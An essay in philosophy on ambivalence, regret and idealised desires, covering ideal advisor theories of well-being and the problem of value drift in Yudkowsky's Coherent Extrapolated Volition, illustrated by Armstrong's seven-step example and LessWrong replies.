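Frankfurt's later view also has a consequence for personal identity. In Greek legend, Agamemnon must sacrifice his daughter at Aulis before his fleet can sail to Troy. Frankfurt says that Agamemnon's love for her and his love for his army define him equally, and that once he gives up either love, the man he had been in a sense no longer exists.

When Agamemnon comes home from the war, his wife murders him. Velleman points out that the story would lose much of its power if she had killed anyone other than the man who sacrificed their daughter. He also quotes a philosopher who described himself as essentially a man of forty with two small boys and two ailing parents. Velleman wonders whether the philosopher still believed this in his sixties, when his parents were dead and his sons had grown up.

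Velleman's own account of persistence is closer to Locke's than to Parfit's. A person's past selves are the people whose experiences he can remember from the inside, and his future selves are those whose experiences he can anticipate in a similar way. They need not share any of his present motives. A crisis like Agamemnon's can destroy a person's sense of who he is. Velleman gives the example of fundamentalist Christian students who felt that a class discussion of same-sex marriage threatened their identities. If they changed their minds, they would have to revise much of what they believed about themselves, and for a time they might not know who they were, but they would still be the same people. He thinks this disruption justifies some resistance, though less than a threat to their survival would.

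This seems right about survival, since Lanzer would survive the loss of his hatred, or even of his love. Parfit's followers can still find some truth in Frankfurt's exaggeration, because they think psychological connectedness matters and comes in degrees. Parfit gave extra weight to traits that distinguish a person from others, and was inclined to give more weight to traits the person values in herself than to those she would like to lose. By that measure, Lanzer would lose a good deal if idealisation removed his love for his father, but less if it removed the hatred he found repugnant.

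### Valuing things that cannot go together

Frankfurt's ambivalent person endorses both of her opposed urges. Marino (2011), in *Ambivalence, valuational inconsistency, and the divided self*, defends people in this position. She counts two values as inconsistent if no possible world contains both of the things valued. Anna's love of teaching and her love of farming are consistent by this definition, since she could do both if the farm were next door to the school. A father who wants his daughter to manage entirely without him, and also wants her to go on needing him, has inconsistent values. Marino argues that holding even inconsistent values is neither irrational nor self-undermining.

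Her conclusion is easier to accept given that Anna and the father both have to settle for less than everything they value. Anna has to because the school is forty miles away, and nobody thinks that makes her mind defective. It isn't clear why the father's mind should be defective just because his conflict would survive any change in circumstances.

In *In Praise of Ambivalence*, Coates (2023) rejects three charges that philosophers from Plato to Frankfurt have brought against divided minds: that ambivalent people cannot settle their wills in the way autonomy requires, that they cannot fully affirm their lives and choices, and that they act in self-defeating ways and so without integrity. The last charge fits Lanzer well, since he ended up putting the stone back in the road. But he defeated himself by acting on two successive intentions that cancelled each other. The father in the previous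 example could have mixed feelings for thirty years and still help his daughter move out without undoing that help.

Intentions seem to need more consistency than desires. The philosopher Michael Bratman, drawing on Frankfurt, holds that people govern themselves only if they have a position on a question, and that inconsistent intentions leave them without one. In *Ambivalence, Incoherence, and Self-Governance*, Brunero raises two objections to this as an explanation of why intentions ought to be consistent. Even if the explanation is faulty, a man who intends to be in both Vienna and Berlin at noon will fail to carry out at least one of those intentions.

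Opposed desires can also be the right response to a situation. Feldman and Hazlett, in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, define ambivalence as unresolved inconsistent desire and argue that it is sometimes appropriate. Suppose two of Anna's friends apply for the only vacancy at her school. She wants each of them to get it, and knows this means wanting each of them to be disappointed. She could make herself wholehearted by backing one, but the other would have reason to think her a worse friend.

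A more basic worry is that an ambivalent person is hard to understand as a person at all. Davidson thought that if we attribute an attitude to a rational person, we must also accept that she does not hold the opposite one. In *Mental Conflict*, an article for the London School of Economics, Hili Razinsky agrees that rationality is part of being a person but denies that this rules out ambivalence. Anna's behaviour supports Razinsky's view. If we knew only that Anna wanted the first friend to get the job, we could not explain why she looks so unhappy at the party to celebrate it.

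### What is left over after a choice

Anna once believed that the nearest doctor to the farm was ten minutes away. She also believed her map, which showed that the drive took an hour. When she noticed the contradiction and checked, the first belief disappeared, and she had no reason to miss it. Later she chose the farm over the school. She still thinks she chose well, and every September she misses her pupils.

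Bernard Williams built an argument on this difference in *Ethical Consistency*, an essay first published in 1965. Beliefs aim at truth, so a person who decides that one of two conflicting beliefs is true gives up the other. But when a person decides to act on one of two conflicting desires, the other may return as regret for what she missed. Williams argued that moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire in this way. Someone who breaks a promise for a good enough reason may regret breaking it without doubting that she acted for the best, and Williams thought this regret could be a reassuring sign that she took her promises seriously. He thought Agamemnon's agony might come from a conviction that neither course was better, rather than from doubt about whether he had picked the better one.

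Many moral theories would say that Agamemnon had only one obligation once he had weighed everything up. Williams objected that this removes the other obligation from the scene, when it is exactly what the regret is about. But keeping both obligations seems to produce a contradiction:

1. Agamemnon ought to spare his daughter.
2. Agamemnon ought to let the fleet sail.
3. He cannot do both.

If he ought to do each, it seems to follow that he ought to do both, a step philosophers call agglomeration. If he ought to do both, he can do both, on the usual principle that nobody is obliged to do the impossible. That contradicts the third statement. Williams kept all three statements and gave up agglomeration, which resembles the rule that would let a writer join all the claims in a book into one.

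Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, accepts Williams's description of moral conflict but finds Williams's solution too crude, because it abandons agglomeration everywhere. If Anna ought to feed the lambs and ought to shut the gate, we want to conclude that she ought to do both. A better logic would allow this inference in ordinary cases and block it in conflicts like Agamemnon's at Aulis.

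Williams's critics have also asked why anyone should regret not acting on a reason they decided against. Fives (2024) argues that Williams needs a further step to explain this. *Conflict, Regret, and Modern Moral Philosophy* (Kahn 2011) discusses a distinction between cancelled and outweighed reasons that may partly explain it. Suppose Anna has promised to drive a neighbour to the station. If he decides not to travel, he cancels her reason to drive him, and she has nothing to regret. If she has to take an injured pupil to hospital instead, her reason is only outweighed, and the neighbour still misses his train. Regret makes sense in the second case because something that mattered has gone wrong, even though Anna did what she should.

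### Opposed feelings and contradictory judgements

An idealised mind could therefore be consistent and still contain regret, as long as the regret doesn't include a false judgement. Anna can be right that the farm was the better choice and that she lost something by leaving the school. But she would contradict herself if she also believed, about the same choice and for the same reasons, that she should have stayed. An idealised Anna could miss her pupils every September, but she could not go on condemning herself for a decision she thought was right.

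Armstrong's calculation for the man who likes bacon shows how a consistent set of values can include such losses. Bacon on Sundays scored 0.86. All the pleasure and all the slimness together would have scored 0.5 plus 0.7, or 1.2. The best available life is therefore 0.34 short, with 0.2 of that in lost pleasure and 0.14 in lost slimness. The man still has something to be sorry about, although his values are fully consistent. A ranking with Sundays at the top would not show these losses.

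Agamemnon's case is harder, because he may think both that he did what he had to do and that he wronged his daughter. If Williams is right about agglomeration, an idealised Agamemnon could consistently believe both. If Williams is wrong, Agamemnon would have to conclude that his obligation to her had given way, and he could grieve for her but not reproach himself. So the dispute about the logic of "ought" affects how much of his guilt would survive idealisation.

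The same separation applies to Lanzer. He cannot consistently believe both that his father was always kind to him and that his father was sometimes cruel, and an idealisation should remove whichever belief is false. Suppose his father was in fact generous on most days and frightening when he lost his temper. Lanzer could know this and both love and hate him for it, because feelings are not statements and opposed feelings don't contradict each other in the way that two beliefs can.

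An idealisation could therefore remove contradictory beliefs about facts, contradictory verdicts on the same act, and intentions that defeat each other, usually without loss. Lanzer would be no less himself if he left stones where he found them. Beliefs a person built her life on are a partial exception. Rodogno argues in *Attachments and the moral psychology of internal conflicts* that inner conflict makes sense only in relation to a person's attachments, and a believer who found that her faith contradicted her views on determinism might suffer badly in giving up either. Like Velleman's students, she would survive the change but would have to work out again who she was.

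Frankfurt would have the idealised person stand behind one of two opposed feelings or values and disown the other, while Velleman, Marino and Coates see no general need for her to do so. Their case seems stronger where each side responds to something true, as it does for Anna's two friends and perhaps for Lanzer's father. It is weaker for cravings and for hatred based on a mistake. Someone could still prefer a calmer ideal, a person who notes every loss accurately and feels nothing about it. She would be free of contradictions, but her mind would be less like a typical human one, and her friends might reasonably doubt that she had ever cared much about what she gave up.

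## The fully informed advisor

A person can be consistent and still be wrong about what would be good for her. Anna's plan to farm may fit everything else she wants and believes, but if she has never tested the soil, it may ruin her. Many philosophers would therefore ask what she would want if she knew the facts. They have to say how many facts she needs, and why the wishes of a woman who knew them all should matter to Anna.

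### How a cat leads to an ideal advisor

The simplest desire theory of well-being holds that a person's life goes well for her to the extent that she gets what she wants. The theory is attractive because it explains why her well-being matters to her. People care about getting what they want, whereas a philosopher's list of good things might include several she doesn't care about.

Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, shows how hard it is to stop correcting this theory after the first correction. Someone who wants a wrench only because he thinks it will do a certain job gains nothing from it if it won't. So desires that rest on false beliefs should not count. Cathy would love to have a cat, but she doesn't want one, only because she wrongly believes she is allergic. So the theory must also count what she would want without the false belief. Dave is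 lonely and has never thought about getting a cat. He has no false beliefs about cats, but he doesn't know what good company they are, and he would want one if he did. So the theory must count what he would want with full information.

Even that may not be enough. A man may believe his friends when they say opera would enrich his life, yet not want to go until he has heard some and perhaps had musical training. Someone too impatient to enjoy raising children might find it immensely rewarding if he became more patient. The desires that count are then those of a person with complete information, wide experience, a thorough education and the right character. Noggle calls this person an ideal observer, while others use the term ideal advisor.

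Each step seems as reasonable as the one before, but the last one lacks a standard, because nothing makes a temperament correct in the way that truth makes a belief correct. Noggle might want a life of meditation if he became more spiritual, and a business degree if he became more worldly. To decide which change would be an improvement, the theorist would already need to know what makes a life go well, which is what the theory was meant to explain. The only neutral option seems to be consulting every character he could possibly develop.

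This gives the actual person very little influence. Suppose Anna has twenty traits, each of which could develop in either of two ways. She then has 1,048,576 possible characters, including her actual one. If they all count equally, her own outlook contributes about a millionth of the result. Yet the theory started from the idea that Anna's good depends on what she wants.

One could try to avoid the series by counting only the desires people already have, such as Dave's desire for companionship, which a cat would satisfy. Noggle replies that wanting companionship is not the same as wanting a cat, just as someone who doesn't know that the morning star is Venus can want to see one without wanting to see the other. If things Dave doesn't want can satisfy his desires, the theory needs a limit on how far this can go. The series begins again here, because opera plus a musical education would satisfy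 many people's desire for good music.

### Railton's advisor

The American philosopher Peter Railton gave the best-known version of the theory in his 1986 essay *Moral Realism*. He imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of his own body, mind, history and circumstances. He calls the result A+. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ found himself in A's position. Roughly, a person's good is "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

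Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. He is dehydrated but can't tell this from how he feels, and milk would make the dehydration worse. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed counterpart, knows this and knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear liquids. He would still want Lonnie to drink them, so they are good for Lonnie and the milk is not.

The advisor gives advice rather than wanting things for himself because his own needs are different. An Anna who knew everything would not want to spend a trial week on the farm, since it could teach her nothing, but the actual Anna probably should. Railton admits that A+ may be unable to set aside his own present desires when he imagines being A. Giving someone full information may change the preferences we hoped to discover, much as asking people about their preferences can.

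Railton also holds that A+'s wishes do not make anything good for A. Clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and situation, and Lonnie-Plus merely responds to those facts. Railton compares this to radioactive decay, where a fully informed physicist's estimate follows the objective probability but does not create it. Any competent doctor could advise Lonnie about his thirst equally well. But whether Anna should farm or teach depends on what she would find worthwhile, so an advisor has to respond to things as Anna would in order to detect which is better for her.

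The advisor also has to want what is good for the actual person. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, points out that the theory doesn't specify what standard the advisor should use. If a fully informed man wanted leisure for himself and hard labour for his actual self, we would conclude that he perversely wished to see his actual self suffer, not that hard labour was good for him. We could require the advisor to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting someone's well-being, which the theory was supposed to define.

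Shemmer suggests a weaker requirement, that the advisor must be able to justify the advice to someone the actual person could reasonably trust. Suppose the advisor has undergone a religious conversion that the evidence allows but doesn't require. He may be glad he converted, but he can't simply tell his unconverted self to convert too. Shemmer thinks the resulting version of the theory is the most coherent one, but that it conflicts with ordinary intuitions about well-being.

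### Why Anna might ignore her advisor

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Norlin (1995) reviews an article of the same title by the philosopher Connie Rosati. Rosati makes two separate arguments against full information accounts of the good.

Rosati argues that what is good for a person must connect with what she cares about, and that an advisor's wishes may fail to do so. For example, a woman might freely tell her friends about their faults. To fully understand how much this hurts them, her advisor must be able to feel with them, and will probably want her to be gentler. But if the woman herself lacks empathy, she may not care what her advisor wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her is obsessed with it.

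Such a woman could say that the advisor isn't really her. But Rosati, as Shemmer reports, thinks the advisor need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, so long as the advisor's viewpoint addresses the concerns that made the actual person want a better view. She worries instead that becoming fully informed changes a personality so much that it could introduce traits that make the advisor someone nobody should take advice from.

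Norlin replies that whether real people would care what their advisors wanted is an empirical question. A person's indifference also may not prove much. Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, describes John, who is convinced that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. When he gets something ordinary that he wanted, he insists it does nothing for him. A desire theorist has to say that John is mistaken and has benefited, so even on a desire theory people can be badly wrong about what is good for them.

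This is a reason not to require that people always recognise their good when they hear of it. A weaker requirement is still possible, because John did at least want the thing he got. Railton accepts a similar requirement. In a passage that Alwood quotes, he says it would be "an intolerably alienated conception" of someone's good to suppose that it might fail to engage him even if he were rational and aware. He and Rosati therefore agree that a person's good must be connected to her responses, but they disagree about how much she can change before those responses no longer show what suits her.

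Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, tries to bridge the gap with the person's own ideals. Rosati had objected that the theory identifies a person with her current motives, so it cannot deal properly with questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu answers that a person's ideals are among her motives. If the blunt woman is sometimes ashamed of her bluntness and wishes she were kinder, she already has a reason to listen to a kinder version of herself. This seems right, but it only helps people who have the relevant ideal, and a woman who was proud of her bluntness would have no such reason. Beaulieu adds that the changes needed to become fully informed are beneficial, but this raises the difficulty about temperaments again, because we need a standard for which changes of character are improvements.

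### An advisor with no character

Rosati also argues that the ideal advisor may be impossible, because it has to compare very different lives. A person can compare liquorice and peach ice cream by tasting both, without acquiring new tastes. But someone choosing between a life spent caring about other people's feelings and one spent stubbornly ignoring them is also choosing whether to develop her own capacity for sympathy or stifle it. To appreciate either life fully, she must already be a certain sort of person. An advisor who could fully appreciate both would have to change character so completely between them that it would have no personality of its own with which to prefer either.

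If the advisor has no settled character, the problem is more fundamental than a change of character, because nothing in the advisor could resemble Anna. If the advisor were a wiser, colder or more devout woman, Anna could still argue about whether that woman was a version of herself.

Norlin objects that Rosati shows only that a fully informed advisor is very puzzling to imagine, not that one is impossible. Novelists offer some support for Norlin, since a good novelist can make both a miser and a saint intelligible and still know which she would rather be. Rosati could answer that understanding the miser well enough to write about him falls short of appreciating his life as he does.

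Norlin also points out that the argument applies only if full information means everything there is to know about a person's options. If it means only what that person is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the theory. An advisor with this more limited knowledge keeps a recognisable character, but she may also keep the limitations that the later corrections were meant to remove. If Anna can't imagine enjoying solitude, a version of her that knows only what Anna could know may reject a solitary life that Anna would have come to love.

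### Living every life and forgetting it

A year before Rosati's article, Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* examined how an advisor could get the experience it needs. He thought that nobody can evaluate some lives without living them, and that living one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias. For example, Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) points out that someone who has already had many kisses can no longer find out what a different first kiss would be like.

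An advisor who lived all of Anna's possible lives in a row would therefore misjudge most of them. Sobel's most promising alternative is for the advisor to live one life, forget it completely, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end. On the discussion forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author set out Sobel's four objections to ideal advisor theories, two of which concern this amnesia model.

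The amnesia model may fail because remembering a life is different from living it. Suppose one of Anna's possible lives is in a convent. While the advisor lives it, prayer fills the day and seems to need no justification. The advisor later regains the memory of this life along with memories of thousands of others, in which Anna was a sailor, a gambler or a mother of six. An advisor who remembers all of these may find the nun's devotion quaint, and may be no better able to judge it than Anna is now.

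The sudden return of so many memories might also drive the advisor mad. We could require that the advisor stay sane, but the only versions of Anna who would stay sane might be too unlike her to speak for her.

Another objection is that Anna's outlook changes over her life, so the fully informed versions of her at different ages, such as twenty and fifty, may give conflicting advice. Choosing one age seems arbitrary, and to combine their advice, we need to know how to weigh one version's preferences against another's. We could make them agree by asking only which life would feel most pleasant, but Anna may want more from her life than pleasant feelings.

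Finally, the advisor may think that Anna would be better off dead. Someone who has had perfect understanding may see an ordinary life much as Anna would see her own life after severe brain damage. The advisor might then wish for Anna's death because her life compares so badly with the advisor's own, even if it is good by ordinary standards.

In *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post about the 1994 article, Gwern argues that these objections require an advisor that never errs. Any advisor, whatever its moral system, will face some questions it cannot answer correctly, so an argument that rules out fallible advisors rules out every advisor. Gwern also thinks Sobel wrongly attributes the human failings of madness and contempt to an ideal being. According to Gwern, Beaulieu argues that one mind with a good enough memory could appreciate differing viewpoints.

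Gwern's reply works well if the advisor's wishes are evidence of what is good for Anna, but less well if they define it, because then the advisor can't be wrong about it. Each human weakness we remove to keep the advisor sane and kind also makes it less like Anna, who would probably not stay sane after remembering ten thousand lives.

### A parliament of selves

crazy88 and the co-author suggest replacing the single advisor with a parliament, an idea they adapt from Nick Bostrom. They have in mind an AI that wants to find out what a person values, as in CEV. The AI would simulate many versions of her, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths. Some of them would become members of the parliament, where they would vote on what she should do and trade votes with each other.

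Suppose Anna's parliament has two members. One stayed at the school, cares most about working with children, and slightly prefers living in town. The other became a farmer, cares most about living in the country, and slightly prefers outdoor work. If they voted separately on where Anna should live and what work she should do, they would tie on both questions. If they trade, the teacher gives up the town, the farmer gives up outdoor work, and they advise Anna to look for a job in a village school, which gives each of them what she cares about most.

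No member has to live more than one life, so the problems with amnesia disappear, and the parliament has a way to settle disagreements. But its members may still think that the actual Anna would be better off dead. None of them has lived all of Anna's possible lives, so they may overrate or underrate what they know. If most of those lives would drive her mad, a random selection of members would produce what crazy88 and the co-author call "a vote by the mad". An accurate simulation of a person may also have moral claims of its own. These flaws might be fatal to a theory that defines Anna's good, but the post's defence is that the AI only needs a reasonably accurate idea of what she values.

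The advice also depends on how the AI chooses the members. If it samples Anna's futures according to how likely they are, and she is most likely to stay at the school, teachers will have a majority. They may then advise her to teach because she was already likely to do so. Voting may also fail to produce a consistent answer, since the vote among Francene's 59,049 repaired selves restored her original circles. Even a clear result might not persuade Anna. One member may vote for the farm because it is lonely, and another because friends will come to stay, and she could hardly share both reasons.

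### Leaving the central concerns alone

Noggle thinks ideal advisor theories go wrong by treating desires too much like beliefs. If we want to know whether a belief is true, it makes sense to remove everything peculiar to one person's point of view, because what is true for Anna is true for everybody. But what is good for Anna may not be good for her cousin, so if we remove everything peculiar to her point of view, we can no longer find out what is good for her.

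Noggle's remedy is to idealise a person only as far as her integrity allows. He uses "integrity" to mean the survival of the concerns, convictions and character that make her life the particular life it is. He takes this idea largely from Schechtman and distinguishes it from numerical identity. Noggle can imagine events that would turn him into a Jesuit monk or a neo-Nazi. Whether or not the neo-Nazi would be the same individual, the present Noggle could not identify with him and would be disgusted to learn that this was his future. He therefore sees no reason why the neo-Nazi's wishes should help determine what is good for him now.

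Noggle pictures a person's mind as a web to decide which changes that person can identify with. At the centre are a few convictions and very general desires, such as a religious faith, a political cause, a commitment to honesty or the wish to raise a family. Most of the person's other beliefs and desires depend on these. Passing wishes, and beliefs about things like the current weather, are at the edge and can change without disturbing the centre. Idealisation should correct only what is at the edge. Cathy can learn that she is not allergic, and Dave can learn about cats, without becoming different people in any sense that matters to them.

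Unlike Frankfurt, Noggle holds that a desire belongs to the centre of the self if much of the person's life depends on it, whether or not she approves of it. Lanzer found his hatred of his father repugnant and disowned it, but if it shaped as much of his life as Freud believed, Noggle would probably have to count it as part of who he was.

No sharp line separates a person's central commitments from their peripheral ones, so integrity comes in degrees. Noggle accepts this, and distinguishes asking what is good for the person someone is now from asking what kind of person to be. He compares the first to asking which move to make in chess, and the second to asking whether to play chess at all. Some cases lie in between. Rosati suggested the example of a man, whom Noggle calls Randy, who has built his life on Ayn Rand's philosophy of selfishness. His family finds him rude and dogmatic, and he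 longs for friends. If his commitments to Rand's philosophy and to friendship are both central, he may have to give one up, and he can use the rest of his values to decide which.

### When the central concern is a mistake

Noggle's rule is harder to accept when a central concern rests on a false belief. Suppose that Clara has spent thirty years trying to clear her brother of a murder that he did commit. She trained as a lawyer for his sake, never married, and made all her friends through the campaign. Her belief in his innocence is as false as Cathy's belief about her allergy, and she has given up much more because of it, but it is at the centre of her web. If idealisation must leave the centre alone, we can't ask what Clara would want if she knew the truth. Her well-being would then depend partly on proving something false, and the mistake would be harder to correct the more of her life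 she had built on it.

A defender of Noggle could say that Clara's belief is less central than it looks. She campaigns because she loves her brother and hates injustice, and she would still do both after learning the truth. An informed Clara would stop filing appeals and would visit him in prison. She would be heartbroken but recognisably Clara, and her advice seems good for the actual Clara.

Some mistakes have no such respectable concerns beneath them. A man might build his whole life on a false theory of racial superiority, and little of his outlook might remain if he lost it. Noggle accepts that evil people can flourish by satisfying evil desires, and Railton also warns against assuming that nobody's good could include repulsive things. Both can still condemn the man's life on moral grounds. But it is odd for a theory to correct a mistake about cats and leave this one uncorrected because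 more of the man's outlook depends on it.

It would be better to correct false factual beliefs wherever they occur, and to protect only the person's concerns from direct alteration. We would then see which concerns the person kept after learning the truth. The answer is reasonably clear for Clara, but there may be no answer for the racist. Noggle compares predicting what he would want after a radical change to guessing what he would want after a lobotomy, since we can't tell which parts of him would remain to determine what he wants. If there is no answer, learning the truth does not show what is good for him as he is, and he still has to decide what kind of person to be.

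### What the information is for

The philosopher David Enoch doubts that desire theorists are justified in idealising people. Changing a watch's battery makes sense because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch could never be wrong and would not need repair. Similarly, if desires make things good for people, it is unclear why we should improve the desires first.

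Sobel, who still regards informed-desire theories as the most plausible account of well-being available, answered Enoch in 2009. He argues that a desire formed in ignorance is, in a sense, for the thing as the person falsely imagines it, and that information makes the desire respond to what the thing is really like. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might clean her palate between flavours, vary the order, and make sure she is equally hungry each time, all without knowing which flavour ought to win.

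Sobel also thinks informed desires are less alien to people than Enoch suggests. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream, but would like it if she did, already has a real connection with it. Visitors to a town ask local people with similar tastes where to eat, and nobody thinks the visitors are giving in to someone else's will.

This is a good reason to tell Anna about the soil and the February mornings, and to let her try the work for a week. It is no reason to make her more spiritual or more worldly, unless she needs such a change to see what some life is like. That may well be true of some lives, and Sobel admits that his defence doesn't remove the problem of the first kisses. If no advisor could have an accurate view of all the options, the theory would lose much of its justification.

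### Letting the actual person choose

Even this limited idealisation may produce several informed Annas who disagree. Railton was not troubled by ties, since several lives could be equally good for one person. He also hoped to break a complete change of beliefs into a series of small, predictable changes, but this would work only if their order made no difference, which he called "a big 'if'". If the order does matter, the Anna who learns about soil first may differ from the Anna who learns about loneliness first.

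We could give authority to whichever informed Anna is most like the present one. But it is unclear whether to measure likeness by how many desires she keeps, how strong they are or how long she has had them, and several candidates may tie. Favouring likeness to the present Anna is also odd, because her present outlook is what needs correcting.

Another proposal is that Anna should do what the idealised self she prefers would want her to do. She would choose this self if she could survey all her idealised selves, each fully informed and consistent, and decide which one she would like to be. People already do something similar when they turn down a powerful job because they don't want to become the sort of person who would succeed in it. One objection is that it seems strange to give Anna the final say when she knows less than any of these selves. The reply is that idealisation has already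 removed the options that rest on error, so she only has to choose among the rest.

This connects the advisor to Anna more closely than a parliament does, because she picks the advisor herself. But it assumes that she would make one definite choice, when her choice between the teacher and the farmer might depend on the weather. She would also judge the candidates by her present tastes. If she is too sociable to see the appeal of a solitary life, she will pass over the contented recluse, who may be right about what she would come to love.

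Her choice would not settle the matter for good either. By next year she may have bought the farm, sold her flat and grown fond of the lambs. Her idealised selves would then have to start from those facts and attachments, which would rule out some of the selves she could have chosen this year.

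## Seven steps of self-improvement that end in alien values

Anna's choice of an ideal self would last only until she had changed enough to prefer another. Someone who keeps revising herself this way may approve of every change and still end up with values she would have hated at the start. This gradual change is called value drift. It is a particular worry for CEV because an AI following this proposal would work out where people's wishes for self-improvement lead and then act on the result.

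### What CEV asks for

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that in one sense Fred wants box B, and calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition. Extrapolating Fred's volition means working out what he would choose if he were better placed to choose.

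Correcting one false belief hardly changes Fred. CEV would also have him think faster, become more the person he wishes he were, and grow up further among other people. Yudkowsky adds the last condition because people shape each other, and a Fred who had reflected alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide. The AI would then act only on wishes that the extrapolated people share. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, suggests that nearly everyone would still object to an AI turning them into paperclips, but that they might never agree about pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips, but not interfere with their choice of toppings.

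The wish to be a better person changes Fred the most. Suppose he decides to kill a man called Steve, saying that Steve hurts people, when in fact he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition, because it would horrify a Fred with less hatred. He distinguishes "human", what we are, from "humane", what we wish we were, and wants CEV to include the wish to be humane.

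Yudkowsky thought this might take us far from who we are now. He measures the distance by how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to her. At a short distance she would agree as soon as she heard it, at a medium distance she would need a long education first, and at a long distance she would find it incomprehensible. He would trust very distant selves more to warn us than to instruct us. If they valued cheesecake for reasons we couldn't understand, that would be a poor reason to fill our lives with it, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying it.

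### From Armstrong 1 to Armstrong 7

Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, imagines how his own volition might go wrong. Armstrong 1, the actual man, wants to be more altruistic towards other people. Armstrong 2 has managed this and wants to go further, so he becomes a perfect utilitarian towards humans and starts to care more about animals. Armstrong 3 can't see why humans should count for more than animals, so he extends his altruism equally to every sentient creature. Armstrong 4 worries that sentience has no clear definition, so he includes all living things.

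Armstrong 5 notices that viruses blur the line between living and non-living things. He decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty. Armstrong 6 thinks the right observer could find beauty in anything, and makes himself value everything. This leaves Armstrong 7 in turmoil, because animals keep eating each other and damaging valuable rocks. He concludes that he should try to destroy all life and preserve the remaining objects in an unchanging world.

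Armstrong thinks this is possible, though he doesn't predict it, and the possibility is enough for him to want his initial values to prevail in any large conflict with his extrapolated ones. He doesn't count it in favour of Armstrong 7's values that they developed from his own, because torture could probably make him accept any values, and those would have developed from his own too.

One could object that torturers would force their values on him, whereas his own wishes lead to Armstrong 7. Armstrong replies that now he has seen where they lead, he wants a different outcome. He would like to be more altruistic, to have control over his motives and to learn more, but if these lead to Armstrong 7, he will have to give up at least one of them, and he isn't sure which.

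CEV has some protection against this. Yudkowsky wanted each person's volition to be extrapolated in the way that person would wish, so the AI should take Armstrong's refusal into account. Yudkowsky also required less agreement for a warning only if it ruled out a small part of the possible futures. A ban on life wouldn't qualify, because it would rule out almost all of them. But to apply the first safeguard before the process reaches Armstrong 7, the AI must be able to recognise when the process is going wrong.

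### Looking for the bad step

Yudkowsky answered Armstrong with a short scene in which a programmer shows the series to a young AI as an example of how CEV should not work. The AI accepts the example and asks which step is the first forbidden one, and what general rule forbids it. In a continuation by another reader, cousin_it, the programmer admits that he isn't clever enough to answer and asks the AI to make him a little smarter. The AI agrees, but first asks him for a general rule about which upgrades are safe.

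Other readers tried to identify the bad step but chose different ones. Manfred chose the first, because "more altruism" sounds admirable but is too vague to preserve anyone's values. Another reader, bartimaeus, objected to the fourth version's reasoning, because an unclear boundary around sentience doesn't make all living things equally sentient. A third, moridinamael, thought the fifth version made the worst mistake, because deciding to value all worthwhile things amounts to deciding to value whatever is valuable. A fourth, lukstafi, accepted most of the series but objected near the end, arguing that someone who values everything needs a justification before destroying things.

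Most of these criticisms seem right. Day has no exact boundary with night, but noon is still different from midnight, and the existence of viruses doesn't make rocks any more alive. An Armstrong who reasoned better should notice such mistakes more easily. Another reader, Larks, suggested a deeper fault. In a search for reflective equilibrium, Armstrong could revise his wish to be altruistic as well as the attachments it conflicts with, but in the series he only revises everything else to fit that wish.

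Armstrong replied to a critic of the last step that the example was only an illustration and readers could substitute their own example of drifting values. That makes the objection harder to answer. Suppose Anna decides each year to become slightly less sentimental. She is right the first few times, when she stops crying over dead lambs and starts sleeping better. After thirty years she cares about nobody. She could have got there without making a logical mistake in any year, and it would be difficult to say when she should have stopped.

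### Whether the first self has a veto

If nobody can state a rule, the person at the start could have the right to refuse. Moridinamael thought Armstrong 1 should have to approve Armstrong 2 before the process went any further. Another reader, nigerweiss, described a stricter check, in which the AI predicts everything a change would lead to and does not make the change if the present person would object to any of it. Nigerweiss pointed out that, under this check, a committed racist would reject every future in which he was no longer racist, however much he had learned on the way.

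Nigerweiss suggested a compromise that allows only two or three steps from the present self. Two steps would take Armstrong to the version of himself who values all sentient creatures equally, and three to the one who extends his altruism to grass. The number of steps is a crude limit, since one step can be much larger than another.

Lukas Gloor denied that the first self, Armstrong 1, should have any vote before following the arguments. Gloor pictured a white man in the eighteenth century who refuses to give black people rights because the same reasons would also support rights for women. The man is horrified by that conclusion because he is ignorant. Armstrong 1 may also have failed to notice that his own values imply something even more absurd than the conclusion he rejects. Gloor agreed that the series was ridiculous, but because of the reasoning at each step, not because of where it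 ended.

Arbital uses a similar example to explain why anyone would want CEV. If the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence and given it their own values, they would have told it to pursue glorious deaths in battle. If they had instead given it CEV and previewed the result, the lack of such deaths might have horrified them. Few people today would want the Greeks to have a veto. But a preview might also reveal a real mistake, so Arbital considers letting one person inspect the result and answer only yes or no. This limits the temptation to rewrite the result, but an ancient Greek inspector would presumably still have rejected it.

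Vratko_Polak compared Armstrong 1 to children who foresee that they will one day care more about work than play, and so look for a safe way to avoid growing up. Adults find this funny, but they judge it by adult values, just as Armstrong 7 would judge Armstrong 1 by his. Another reader doubted that values change so much, since many adults put up with work mainly to keep the life they enjoyed as children. Armstrong answered that his colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford had discussed whether it would be right to create beings with adult intelligence and children's preferences. If such beings are possible, a person's abilities and values can change separately, and the person could accept one change without the other.

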